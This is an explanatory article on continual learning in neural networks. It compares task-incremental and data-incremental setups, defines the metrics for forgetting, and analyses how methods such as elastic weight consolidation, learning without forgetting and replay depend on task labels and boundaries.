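# Task-incremental and data-incremental continual learning: how the setup changes the results, and which one deployed systems face

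## What task-incremental and data-incremental learning are

Continual learning is the training of a machine-learning model on a stream of data, which arrives over time, so that the model learns what is new and keeps what it learned earlier. The data in the stream change. For example, a driving system encounters snow for the first time, or a shop adds products to its catalogue. Experimenters usually divide the stream into tasks, each of which may be a set of classes, a domain or a period of time. A task label is given to the model to identify which task an example belongs to.

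In task-incremental learning, a model learns tasks one after another and is given the task label during both training and testing. In data-incremental learning, a single model is updated on a changing stream of data and never receives a task label. Much of the research on forgetting developed around task-incremental learning, but many deployed systems are closer to data-incremental learning.

### Why networks forget, and two simple answers

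A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to reduce the loss. The loss measures the network's error on the current training examples. When those examples all come from a new task, each adjustment moves the weights towards values that suit the new task and, most likely, away from values that suited the old one. The loss does not reflect growing errors on the old task, because it includes no examples from that task.

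Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) that Hinton and co-workers guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. But experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 found that simple networks lost most of what they knew after even a little training on new data. McCloskey and Cohen called the loss "catastrophic" because it was so much worse than human forgetting, and it became known as catastrophic forgetting. The same network can learn both tasks well if their examples are mixed together, so a shortage of capacity does not explain the loss.

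Two simple responses to new data need no special method. Fine-tuning continues training on the new data alone. It takes relatively little compute and shows how much a network forgets when nothing is done to prevent it. Retraining from scratch trains a fresh model on all the data together, so the order in which the data arrived doesn't matter. In experiments this is called joint training, and its accuracy is generally treated as the upper limit. Retraining requires keeping all the old data and repeating the whole training run, which storage limits, privacy law or the energy bill may rule out. Companies still tend to retrain periodically, according to the 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues. To be worth using, a continual learning method therefore has to retain more than fine-tuning does and come close enough to the accuracy of retraining with few enough resources.

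*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) illustrates how much results can differ between the two setups. The experiment used 20 tasks, each made of handwritten digits rotated by a different fixed angle. A plain network trained on the tasks in sequence, seeing each example once, finished with an average accuracy of 53%. The same network reached 83% when the same data was shuffled. With five passes over each task, accuracy rose to 89% on the shuffled data but fell to 43% on the sequence, because more training on the current task made the network forget more of the others.

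### Task-, domain- and class-incremental learning

Whether a model has forgotten something depends partly on the question used to test it. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) bases the most widely used classification of setups on this idea. In an example from its supplement, a network trains first on photographs of cats and chickens, and later on photographs of dogs and ducks. It is then shown a new photograph of a duck.

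In task-incremental learning, the photograph comes with its task label, so the question is "Is it a dog or a duck?" For a photograph from the first task, the question would be "Is it a cat or a chicken?" The network never has to distinguish a duck from a chicken. In domain-incremental learning, there is no task label, but the network doesn't need to identify the task because the question for both tasks is "Is it a mammal or a bird?" In class-incremental learning, there is also no task label, and the question covers every class so far: "Is it a cat, a chicken, a dog or a duck?"

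Written as functions, with x for the input, c for the task label and y for the answer within the task, the network must learn

- task-incremental: (x, c) → y
- domain-incremental: x → y
- class-incremental: x → (c, y)

The last line shows why class-incremental learning is the hardest of these. To answer "duck", the network must also infer that the photograph belongs to the second task, which a task-incremental experiment would tell it. Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental learning*, trace two extra causes of error to this. One is inter-task confusion, which arises because the network never trained on ducks and chickens together, so nothing in training pushed it to learn the features that tell them apart. The other is a bias towards recent classes, whose outputs tend to dominate, so the network labels chickens from the earlier task as ducks. Drifting weights cause errors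 in all of these setups, but a task label at test time removes both extra causes.

The label also permits a different architecture, in which the network has a separate output layer, or head, for each task and the label selects the head. Researchers call this a multi-head network, while a single-head network has one output layer for all tasks. It is even possible to train a separate network for each task, which prevents forgetting entirely. Van de Ven and colleagues therefore consider the real challenge of task-incremental learning to be sharing what the tasks have in common, not avoiding forgetting. In the extreme case where every task contains a single class, the task label is itself the answer, as Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) point out in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*.

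In practice, the task-incremental setup also makes learning easier in other ways. In the version that *A continual learning survey* (De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues, 2019) uses to compare eleven methods, all the data for a task are available at once. The network can train on them repeatedly, in reshuffled order, until it converges. The data then become unavailable and the next task begins. De Lange and colleagues agree with earlier critics that multi-head testing hides the true difficulty of continual learning, but they chose it because it let them compare existing methods without major changes.

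These three definitions concern the test and don't specify what information the network has during training. Van de Ven and colleagues note that task- and class-incremental experiments often assume labels are available during training, and that domain-incremental papers should state whether the learner had labels or boundaries.

### Data-incremental learning: the learner and the evaluator

In *Continual Prototype Evolution*, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2020) proposed a method and a framework that splits a continual learning system into two agents, a learner that updates the model and an evaluator that tests it. They used the framework to define data-incremental learning, which concerns the training side.

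The learner draws examples from the stream S. The part of the stream it can access at any moment is called the horizon D, and it may process that part any number of times. If the horizon is the whole stream (D = S), this is ordinary offline training. At the opposite extreme, the horizon is a single batch B, the handful of examples used for one update of the weights. Anything the learner keeps after the horizon has moved on, such as stored examples or a copy of an older model, has to fit into a separate operational memory. The framework therefore distinguishes how much of the stream the learner can access from how much it can store from the past.

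The evaluator works independently on its own evaluation stream, either on demand or at fixed intervals. It can keep test examples of everything the learner has seen, which measures retention and is the usual practice in continual learning. Alternatively, it can test only on current data. This is usual in research on concept drift, where relationships in the data change over time and old patterns may no longer hold.

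The setups differ in whether an example arrives as a pair (x, y), input and correct answer, or as a triple (x, y, t), where t identifies the task, class subset or domain that makes up the current horizon. The comparison below follows De Lange and Tuytelaars. Its last column shows whether the examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, as they would be in a well-shuffled dataset.

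| Setup | Learner receives | Evaluator receives | Horizon: what the learner can see at once | Unchanging distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online learning | (x, y) | (x, y) | one batch | yes |
| Task-incremental | (x, y, t) | (x, y, t) | all data of one task | no |
| Class-incremental | (x, y, t) | (x, y) | all data of one subset of classes | no |
| Domain-incremental | (x, y, t) | (x, y) | all data of one domain | no |
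| Data-incremental | (x, y) | (x, y) | any part of the stream, from one batch to just short of the whole | no |

Like ordinary online learning, data-incremental learning has no t, but it does not assume that the data keep the same distribution. In the animal example, photographs would arrive in any order. Dogs might start appearing among the cats, the chickens might stop for a while and return, and no signal would mark these changes. At test time the network would choose among all the answers it had learned.

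Data-incremental learning overlaps with the domain- and class-incremental settings. An experiment of either kind also meets the definition of data-incremental learning if it hides the task labels during training as well as at test time. The terms overlap because domain- and class-incremental describe what the learner must predict at test time, while data-incremental describes what information the learner and evaluator lack.

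A data-incremental learner may still create its own t from the statistics of the stream. *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method that does this for a language model by deciding, for each batch, whether to reuse a group of parameters, enlarge it or start a new one. On a sequence of text datasets, the method's decisions did not always match the boundaries people had drawn between them. It started new groups at some of the boundaries, but it also enlarged a group in the middle of a dataset when the text there became more varied.

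That supports one reason De Lange and Tuytelaars gave for leaving t out, which was that the choice of where one task ends and the next begins can be arbitrary and can bias the result. For some problems, the choice may not even be meaningful. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) describes a robot that pushes boxes whose internal weight distribution changes over time. The robot should carry over what it knows as this happens, but no discrete label fits the change.

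### Test-time labels, announced boundaries, repeated passes

Papers on continual learning often conflate three questions: whether the model has a task label at test time, whether it is given the task boundaries (where one task ends and the next begins) during training, and whether it may train on the same data more than once.

In their 2024 chapter, van de Ven and colleagues note that "task-incremental" and "task-based" are confused. Task-based means that the training data change one task at a time with clear boundaries, while task-incremental means that the task identity is available to the network at test time. Most class-incremental experiments are task-based but not task-incremental. A system can use a task label to choose its behaviour and a task boundary to decide when to consolidate what it has learned, a distinction that Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) draw for systems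 that learn from rewards in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*. Many methods depend on boundaries because they carry out some essential step only at the end of a task.

A task label on every training example usually reveals the task boundaries too, since the label changes there. But if tasks can return, announcing a boundary does not identify which old task is back. Task labels can also be available without sharp boundaries. The supplement to *Three types of incremental learning* describes a stream of digits in which each pair of digits fades in and out over a thousand steps, and the learner had task labels during training in two of the three versions of the experiment. This is a counterexample to *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025), which infers that there can be no task labels without boundaries.

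Class labels can also reveal the task. If no class appears in more than one task, a batch containing only 3s and 4s must come from the task with those two classes. In *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes*, Zeno, Golan and colleagues (2018) used this by training only the outputs for classes present in the current batch. On Split MNIST, a benchmark that divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two, this raised average accuracy in the class-incremental setup from about 20% to about 50% without giving the learner any new information. Withholding the task label is therefore a weaker restriction than it seems if the experimenter has split the stream by class.

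The usual term for limiting repeated passes is online continual learning, in which the model processes each new batch as it arrives, usually once. This limit can be combined with any answer to the other two questions. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato showed their network each example once and supplied the task label throughout, whereas a data-incremental learner with a wide horizon can go over unlabelled data many times. *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers* (2021) also treats the number of passes as a separate choice, on the grounds that a single-pass rule tests how efficiently an algorithm uses its examples and how well it copes with noisy updates. The library that Li, Liu and colleagues present in *LibContinual* (2025) has separate settings for the number of passes and the test-time label. However, the survey *Lifelong Representations* (July 2026) lists "online / task-free" as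 a single protocol.

The term "task-free" goes back to *Task-Free Continual Learning* (Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars, 2018). Its system learns from a stream whose distribution may change suddenly or gradually, without being told when. The system also learns online, with a buffer of at most 100 difficult examples, which may be how "task-free" came to be associated with "online". Current usage is often stricter. *LargeMonitor* (2026) defines online task-free learning as seeing each example only once, with no task boundaries or task labels in training or at test time. This is data-incremental learning with a horizon of one batch. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026) uses the two terms more carefully, dividing online learning into task-based and task-free kinds.

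"Task-agnostic" is used even less consistently. Zeno and colleagues used it for learning in which the task boundaries are unknown both in training and at test time. In 2024 van de Ven and colleagues listed four meanings: no task label at test time, no task label in training, no notice of a switch, or no discrete tasks. In Li and colleagues' library, the "task-agnostic" setting selects plain class-incremental learning. *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) uses the term only for missing task labels and uses "boundary-agnostic" for missing boundaries. *Sequoia* (2021), a software framework, has perhaps the tidiest arrangement, ordering the setups by what they assume. It begins with continuous change and no task information, then assumes that tasks are discrete, then that the learner can observe the boundaries, and finally that the learner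 can also observe the task label, which gives task-incremental learning.

Updates on dated batches, such as a model that receives new data every month, don't fit neatly under any of these names. The most useful concept for them is what van de Ven and colleagues call an experience, a portion of the stream that the learner can use freely before moving on to the next. Each month of data is one experience. The learner may go over it several times, so the setup need not be online. The learner knows when a new month begins, but the calendar sets this boundary, and the data may have shifted mid-month or not at all. Continual learning research tends to ignore this. Giannini, Ziffer and colleagues (2024), in *Streaming Continual Learning for Unified Adaptive Intelligence in Dynamic Environments*, observe that it assumes an abrupt change with every new experience, while the neighbouring field of streaming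 machine learning tries to detect when changes occur.

If a model receives new training data each month, the setup can be classified by how the month is used. It is data-incremental, with a horizon of one month, if the month only determines when the data arrives and the model doesn't use it to answer later questions. It is domain-incremental if the experimenter declares each month a domain and a method uses the switch between months. It is task-incremental only if every test question comes with its month and the model uses that month to choose its answer, for instance through a separate output head for each month.

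### Measuring accuracy and forgetting

The standard measures are computed from a table of test accuracies. For T tasks, let R(i, j) be the accuracy on the test set of task j after the model finishes training on task i. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced the first two measures below, and Chaudhry and colleagues introduced the third.

- Average accuracy = (1/T) × the sum of R(T, j) over j = 1, …, T
- Backward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) × the sum of [R(T, j) − R(j, j)] over j = 1, …, T − 1
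- Forgetting = (1/(T − 1)) × the sum of [best R(l, j) over l = 1, …, T − 1, minus R(T, j)] over j = 1, …, T − 1

Average accuracy is the final model's mean accuracy across all tasks. It doesn't show which tasks the model does well on. A model with 0% on the first of two tasks and 100% on the second has the same average as a model that learned the first perfectly and then stopped learning. Backward transfer compares the final accuracy on each task with the accuracy just after training on it. A negative value means accuracy fell, and a positive one means that later tasks helped. Forgetting compares the final accuracy on each task with the best accuracy the model ever had on it.

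Here is a small case with four tasks. The first column is an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, and the other figures are invented.

| After training on | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 | Test on task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.70 | | | |
| Task 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | | |
| Task 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | |
| Task 4 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, (0.50 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.90) / 4 = 0.725. Subtracting the diagonal from the bottom row gives backward transfer of −0.20, −0.20 and −0.10 for the first three tasks, with a mean of about −0.17. Forgetting is the average drop from each task's peak accuracy, (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.20. The two measures differ in size because task 1 improved from 0.70 to 0.80 while the model was learning task 2, and backward transfer measures the drop from 0.70 instead of the 0.80 peak.

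The same metric name can refer to different formulas, so readers have to check which one a paper uses. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022), whose images are ordered by time, defines backward transfer as the plain average of all entries below the diagonal. For the model in the table above, this definition gives +0.70, while the older formula gives −0.17.

In class-incremental testing, the number of possible answers grows as the network learns new classes. In the animal example, the network chooses between two answers when it is first tested on cats and chickens, and among four when it is last tested on them. Some of the drop in its score would appear even if it had forgotten nothing, because choosing among more answers is harder.

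Backward transfer and forgetting both need a task split, meaning a decision about where to cut the stream, even if the learner trained with no labels and no boundaries. Without a split, there is no moment "just after task j" and no separate test set for task j. The choice of split also affects the result, even for the same run of the same single-head model. Suppose the evaluator counts tasks 1 and 2 as one task and tasks 3 and 4 as another, with test sets of equal size. After the first half of the stream, accuracy on the first big task is (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85. At the end it is (0.50 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.60. Average accuracy is still 0.725, but backward transfer is now −0.25 and forgetting is 0.25.

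Testing more often helps with only half of this, because it adds rows to the table but each column is still a task that somebody has defined. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato mention that the table can have more rows than there are tasks, up to one for every training example. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) points out that experimenters typically test only when a task has ended, so extra rows can expose losses that the usual schedule misses. Between those tests, accuracy on old tasks may drop sharply and then recover, which is called the stability gap.

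One way to avoid the columns is to test on each new batch just before training on it, which data-stream researchers call prequential evaluation. This needs no task split, but it doesn't measure how much the model forgets. When CLEAR is run this way, each old test set becomes training data, and the benchmark no longer reports backward transfer. Giannini and colleagues suggest using the procedure to measure how fast a model adapts and adding test sets for selected concepts to check for forgetting, though someone still has to choose those concepts.

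## Theory: how methods use task labels and what a label is worth

Most methods for preventing forgetting rely on task boundaries during training, because they have to save something when a task ends. Some also need the task label at test time to choose which part of the network to use. The table below follows *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020), which lists what each of the main families of methods depends on.

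| Method | What happens at a task boundary in training | Needs a task label at test time? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate parameters for each task | The old parameters stop changing and new ones start training | Yes |
| Elastic weight consolidation | The learner saves the weights and computes how important each one is | No |
| Learning without forgetting | The learner records the old network's outputs | Yes, in its original form |
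| Replay with memory divided by task | The learner reallocates the memory | No |
| Replay with reservoir sampling | Nothing | No |

Any of these methods can also run on a multi-head network, where the task label selects the head even if the method doesn't otherwise use it.

### Separate heads and separate networks

A multi-head network also uses the task label during training, to choose which head to train. All tasks share the layers below the heads, so training on a new task still changes those layers. An old head keeps its weights but receives different features from these layers, so its answers get worse. Multiple heads therefore reduce forgetting but don't prevent it.

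Separate networks prevent forgetting. Suppose each task c has its own parameters θ_c, and the answer to an input x from task c is f(x; θ_c). Training on task 5 changes only θ_5. In the notation of the accuracy table, R(i, j) stays equal to R(j, j) for every later i, so backward transfer and forgetting are both zero. This holds for any number of tasks of any kind, provided the task label is available to select the right θ_c.

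With a separate network for each task, backward transfer is always zero, so learning a later task can never improve performance on an earlier one. If each network starts from random weights, earlier tasks don't help with later ones either. T tasks also need T networks, so either the total number of parameters grows with T or each network gets only 1/T of a fixed total. The main challenges in the task-incremental setup are therefore transfer and efficiency. *Three types of incremental learning* compares the setup to learning several musical instruments, where the player always knows which instrument to play and what matters is whether practice on one helps with the others.

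Methods such as PackNet and Hard Attention to the Task (HAT) avoid the extra networks by keeping a single network and giving each task a mask, which marks the parts of the network that the task uses. A mask takes less memory than a network, but using masks still requires knowing when a task ends and which mask to apply at test time.

An unlabelled stream requires a detector to determine when to start a new set of parameters during training, and a gate to select which set to use at test time. De Lange and colleagues cite Expert Gate as an example of a gate. It trains one autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it) per task, and uses these autoencoders to select among the task networks. If the gate selects the wrong network, the system gives a wrong answer even though the right network is intact.

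### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation, which is probably the best-known regularisation method. It uses one network and makes some weights harder to change than others. Let θ*_A be the weights after training on task A. While training on task B, the network minimises

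L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) × Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

L_B is the loss on task B, λ sets how much the old task counts, and F_i is the importance of weight i to task A. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights.

For example, suppose two weights both equal 0 after task A, and the new loss for each is ½(θ − 1)², so both would move to 1 without a penalty. With λ = 1, each weight settles at 1/(1 + F_i), so a weight with F_i = 9 moves only to 0.1, while one with F_i = 1/9 moves to 0.9.

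The importance F_i is a diagonal element of the Fisher information matrix. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, gives the exact definition, which for a classifier is

F_i = average over old inputs x of Σ_y p(y | x) × (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θ_i)², computed at θ = θ*_A

F_i is large if a small change in weight i would change the predicted probabilities a lot. Computing it requires both the data from task A and the weights after training on that task. A learner that can't keep old data has both only between the last update on task A and the arrival of task B, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues computed F at each task switch. The learner uses the task boundary to determine when to save the weights, when to compute F and which data to average over.

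Implementations often approximate F, and when van de Ven compared five ways of computing it, common shortcuts slightly lowered the best accuracy on a harder benchmark and could change the best value of λ by orders of magnitude. Some published results for the method are therefore probably lower than they needed to be.

With more than two tasks, the learner can store a set of weights and F values for each task and add up the penalties. The online version described in *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) keeps a single penalty that uses the most recent weights and a running update of F. In a multi-head network, the penalty applies only to the shared layers, as in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), because training on later tasks does not change the old heads.

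#### Why the timing matters

Kirkpatrick and colleagues justify the penalty with Bayes' rule. For data A followed by data B,

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B)

where the formula assumes that A and B are independent given the weights. All the information about A is in the term p(θ | A), the probability of each setting of the weights given the old data. Nothing in this rule requires tasks. In principle, a learner could update the distribution after every example.

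The boundary matters because elastic weight consolidation replaces the exact distribution, which is far too complicated to compute for a neural network, with a Gaussian centred on θ*_A. This approximation makes most sense at a minimum of the old loss, where the slope is zero and the curvature describes how the loss changes nearby. At an arbitrary point in a stream, the old loss may still have a slope. The penalty leaves out that slope and pulls the weights towards values that were never good for the old data. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* describes streams without boundaries as a particular challenge for parametric Bayesian methods.

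An unlabelled stream therefore needs a rule for when to consolidate. Fixed intervals are the simplest choice, but the length of the interval matters. The gradient of the penalty is λF_i(θ_i − θ*_i), which is zero when the current weights equal the saved ones. If the online version saved new weights after every update, the penalty would have no effect and the method would be identical to fine-tuning. If it saved them only once, it would protect only the beginning of the stream.

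The other option is to infer the tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did this in the same paper, for an agent that learned ten Atari games, which came in a random order and could return. They added a task-recognition module that modelled the observations from each game and created a new model when that explained recent data better than the existing ones. The agent used the inferred task to select a short-term replay memory and a small set of game-specific parameters. Giving it the true task labels instead improved its performance only modestly. However, Atari games look very different from one another, so recognising them is easier than noticing a gradual change in one kind of data.

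A system like this can still count as task-free. Meinert and colleagues use a definition that rules out task identities and boundaries supplied from outside the complete learning system but lets the system infer its own.

### Learning without forgetting

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, proposed a method that protects the network's outputs instead of its weights. It stores no old examples. When a new task arrives, the method works as follows:

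1. Run every new training image through the current network and record the probabilities from the old heads.
2. Add a new head, with random weights, for the new classes.
3. Train only the new head until it converges.
4. Train the whole network, so that the new head matches the correct answers and the old heads match the recorded probabilities.

In the animal example, the network would first run photographs of dogs and ducks through its cat-or-chicken head. It might give one dog an 80% probability of being a cat. That output is meaningless as a classification, but reproducing it later helps keep the old head working as before.

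The method copies the old model in step 1. The learner can store the recorded probabilities, or keep a frozen copy of the network and compute them when needed. Either way, it must make the copy between the end of the old task and the start of training on the new one.

Knowledge distillation means training one network to reproduce another's outputs. The loss in step 4 is L_new + λ_o × L_old, plus ordinary weight decay. L_old is the cross-entropy between the recorded and current probabilities. Li and Hoiem first take the square root of each probability and rescale the results to add up to 1. This turns 90% and 10% into 75% and 25%, so the less likely answers count for more. *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (2021) extends the method to a longer sequence of tasks by applying the distillation loss to every earlier head.

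The method has a weakness even with perfect boundaries, because it checks the old heads only on new images. Li and Hoiem acknowledge that these may be a poor sample of the old task's images, though the method still worked well in their experiments. De Lange and colleagues report that the method is vulnerable to domain changes between tasks.

To use distillation on an unlabelled stream, the experimenter has to replace the separate heads with a single one and decide when to refresh the saved copy of the model. Immediately after a refresh, the old and current outputs are identical, so the distillation loss has zero gradient. Refreshing the copy after every update would therefore provide no protection, as with elastic weight consolidation. If the learner made its copy some time after an unannounced change in the data, the copy would already have lost part of what it was supposed to preserve.

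### Replay and reservoir sampling

Replay stores some old examples in a buffer and mixes them into the batches of new data, so the loss includes errors on a small sample of the old data. The way replay chooses which examples to store determines how much it depends on tasks.

Some replay methods divide the buffer evenly between tasks. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (2019) points out that they need task boundaries to do this. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's Gradient Episodic Memory also needs the task label of each stored example, because it sets a separate constraint for each old task that an update must not increase the loss on that task's stored examples.

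Reservoir sampling avoids this. It keeps a random sample of fixed size from a stream of unknown length. For a buffer with M places, the procedure is:

1. Store the first M examples.
2. When example number i arrives, draw a whole number j at random from 1 to i.
3. If j is at most M, put the new example in place j and discard the one that was there. Otherwise, discard the new example.

After i examples, every example seen so far has the same probability M/i of being in the buffer. The proof is by induction. The newest example enters with probability M/i, because M of the i possible numbers lead to storage. Now take any older example, and suppose that it was in the buffer with probability M/(i − 1) before this step. The new example replaces it only if j is the number of its place, which has probability 1/i. It therefore survives with probability (i − 1)/i, and

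M/(i − 1) × (i − 1)/i = M/i

The procedure uses only i, the number of examples so far, so it needs no task labels, task boundaries or knowledge of when the stream will end. After 10,000 examples, each example has a 2% chance of being in a buffer of 200. A period that supplied a fifth of the data has 40 places on average, whether or not anyone has defined it as a task.

Reservoir sampling gives every past example an equal chance of being in the buffer even when the distribution changes, though De Lange and colleagues describe it as assuming an unchanging distribution. If the correct answers have changed, however, replay will keep training the network on outdated ones.

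The buffer can also miss rare classes entirely. In the same stream of 10,000 examples, a class with only ten examples would be missing from the buffer about 82% of the time. Even common classes can disappear from a very small buffer. If there are C equally common classes and the buffer has room for C examples, the probability that a particular class is missing is about (1 − 1/C)^C. This gives the figures in *Rethinking Experience Replay* (2020), 25% for two classes and close to 37% for a large number. The paper solves this by balancing the buffer by class, which requires only the class labels that a supervised learner already has.

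Replay can also make distillation work without boundaries. In Dark Experience Replay, proposed by Buzzega and colleagues, the buffer stores each example x with z, the network's raw outputs for x at the time of storage. Later training adds the penalty α‖z − h(x)‖², where h(x) is the current output. The stored outputs come from many moments in training, so the method needs no rule for when to copy the model. Just after a sudden change in the data, the buffer may store poor outputs for examples the network has barely learned, so a second version of the method also trains on the correct answers for stored examples.

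### What a task label is worth at test time

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, split class-incremental prediction into two parts. By the law of total probability, the probability of a class given an input x is a sum over all tasks k:

P(class | x) = Σ_k P(class | x, task k) × P(task k | x)

In the standard class-incremental setup each class belongs to exactly one task. Every other term in the sum is zero, which leaves

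P(class | x) = P(class | x, task) × P(task | x)

The factor P(class | x, task) is within-task prediction, such as telling a dog from a duck. The factor P(task | x) is task inference, such as working out that a photograph belongs to the task with dogs and ducks. In task-incremental learning, the task label is given, so P(task | x) is 1 and only within-task prediction remains.

A system that first chooses a task and then a class within it must get both right. If it chooses the right task 70% of the time, has 95% within-task accuracy, and makes the two kinds of error independently, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5%. Without independence, accuracy would still be between 65%, if the errors never coincide, and 70%, if they coincide as often as possible. Perfect within-task prediction would raise accuracy only to 70%, so almost all the room for improvement is in task inference, which a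 task-incremental test doesn't measure.

A system that multiplies each task's probability by the class probabilities within that task can do better than one that commits to a task first. Suppose the network is given an image of a duck and assigns 55% to the cat-and-chicken task and 45% to the dog-and-duck task. Within the first task it assigns 50% each to cat and chicken, so each gets 0.55 × 0.50 = 27.5% overall. Within the second it assigns 95% to duck, which gets 0.45 × 0.95, or about 43%. Duck has the highest overall probability, so the final answer is correct even though the network gave the wrong task the higher probability.

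#### The theorem and its conditions

Kim and colleagues state their main result in terms of cross-entropy, the usual training loss. For one example, it is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. If the within-task loss is at most ε and the task-inference loss is at most δ, then the class-incremental loss is at most ε + δ, because the probabilities multiply and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. For an input where the right class gets 0.95 within its task and the right task gets 0.70, the two losses are about 0.05 and 0.36, and the task label removes the second.

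They also proved the converse, that a low class-incremental loss implies a low loss on both parts. Good within-task prediction and good task inference are therefore necessary and sufficient for a low class-incremental loss, even in a network that never computes them separately.

The result has several conditions:

- The classes within a task do not overlap, so no input belongs to two of them.
- The tasks do not overlap either. If a class appears in two batches of data, Kim and colleagues assign it to the earlier task and treat the later examples as extra training data.
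- The model has already finished training. The theorem does not describe how forgetting happens or how to reach a low loss.

Domain-incremental learning violates the second condition because the same classes appear in every task. The sum over tasks then has more than one term, and misidentifying the task may not make the predicted class wrong.

The division of errors between within-task prediction and task inference depends on how the classes are split into tasks, which a data-incremental stream does not specify. If every class is its own task, within-task prediction is always perfect and all the errors come from task inference. If all the classes form one task, the reverse is true. The model's overall accuracy is the same in both cases, so without agreed tasks there is no single figure for how good it is at task inference.

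#### Task inference as detecting unfamiliar data

A network that learned each task separately must infer the task when an input comes without a task label. Kim and colleagues connect this problem to out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising that an input does not come from the data a model learned. A system with one detector per task can rescale the detectors' scores to add up to 1 and use them as task probabilities. Kim and colleagues proved that good detectors give good task inference, and that good task inference also implies good detectors.

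However, the probability assigned to the right task falls as tasks are added, even if each detector stays equally accurate. Suppose every detector gives the right verdict a probability of 95%. With ten tasks, the right task's detector has a score of 0.95 and the nine others have 0.05 each, so the right task gets 0.95/1.40, or 68%. With a hundred tasks, it gets only 16%.

In one experiment, replacing the way HAT learned each task with a stronger detection method raised accuracy from 41% to 63% without a task label, and from 84% to 92% with one. Of the images the network classified correctly with the label, the share it also classified correctly without it rose from about 49% to 69%, so most of the gain in accuracy without the label came from better task inference.

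Later papers refine this approach. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, argue that ordinary out-of-distribution detectors ignore useful information in a continual learner's models of the other tasks and in any replay data from them. *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* (2023) proves that class-incremental learning is possible in principle, but the proof assumes, among other things, that out-of-distribution detection is learnable. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) extends the theory to inputs that belong to none of the known tasks.

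### Why a weight penalty does not separate old classes from new ones

Elastic weight consolidation needs no task label at test time, but without one the network may confuse classes from different tasks, even if it has forgotten nothing, because it never learned to tell them apart. Suppose the method protects the first task perfectly, so that a photograph of a chicken still produces an output of 4 for chicken and 1 for cat. After the second task, the same photograph also produces an output for duck, say 6. With the task label, the network compares only the chicken and cat outputs and answers "chicken". Without it, the network compares all the outputs and answers "duck".

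Training on the second task encourages this mistake because it favours the recent classes and includes no photographs of chickens to keep the duck output low. The penalty can't make up for the missing photographs, because its importance values come from the end of the first task. If the network had no duck output then, the penalty doesn't cover that output's weights. If it did have one, training on cats and chickens had already pushed the output so low that small changes to its weights barely affected the predictions. F, which measures the effect of small changes, is therefore low for those weights, and the penalty lets them move a long way. The exact distribution p(θ | A) would rule out such a large move, since it would make the correct answers for the first task very unlikely, but the Gaussian approximation loses that information.

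Learning without forgetting has a similar gap. It preserves the cat and chicken outputs on photographs of dogs and ducks, but includes no photographs of chickens. Training only the outputs for the current classes, as Zeno and colleagues did, reduces the bias towards recent classes. But *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers* notes that this method does not train the network to distinguish classes from different tasks.

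Replay addresses the problem directly. When a stored image of a chicken appears in a batch with new images of ducks, a high duck output for the chicken increases the loss, so training lowers that output. Kim and colleagues think this is why replay gives better task inference than regularisation, although a small buffer provides only a few such examples.

Another solution is to avoid training the classes against each other. *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers* trains a separate model for each class, which estimates p(x | y), the probability of an input given its class. It then uses Bayes' rule to choose the class:

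p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) × p(y)

During the second task, the recent data contain only dogs and ducks, which distorts p(y | x) but not p(x | duck), because p(x | duck) depends only on what ducks look like. Each class effectively becomes its own task, and the class label determines which model to train. The method therefore works on a supervised stream in any order, with no task boundaries and no stored examples. It needs a lot of computation at test time, because the system has to evaluate the input under every class's model. The main experiments used 10,000 random samples for each of these evaluations.

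### Perfect memory and computational hardness

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, asked what it would take to avoid forgetting completely. They start with a criterion that says whether given weights are good enough for a task, such as an error below some limit. For each task t, let SAT_t be the set of all weights that meet the criterion. An optimal continual learner must always have weights that are good enough for every task so far, so after task t its weights must lie in the intersection

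SAT_1 ∩ SAT_2 ∩ … ∩ SAT_t

It must achieve this for every sequence of tasks from some permitted collection, and it can't go back to old data it hasn't stored.

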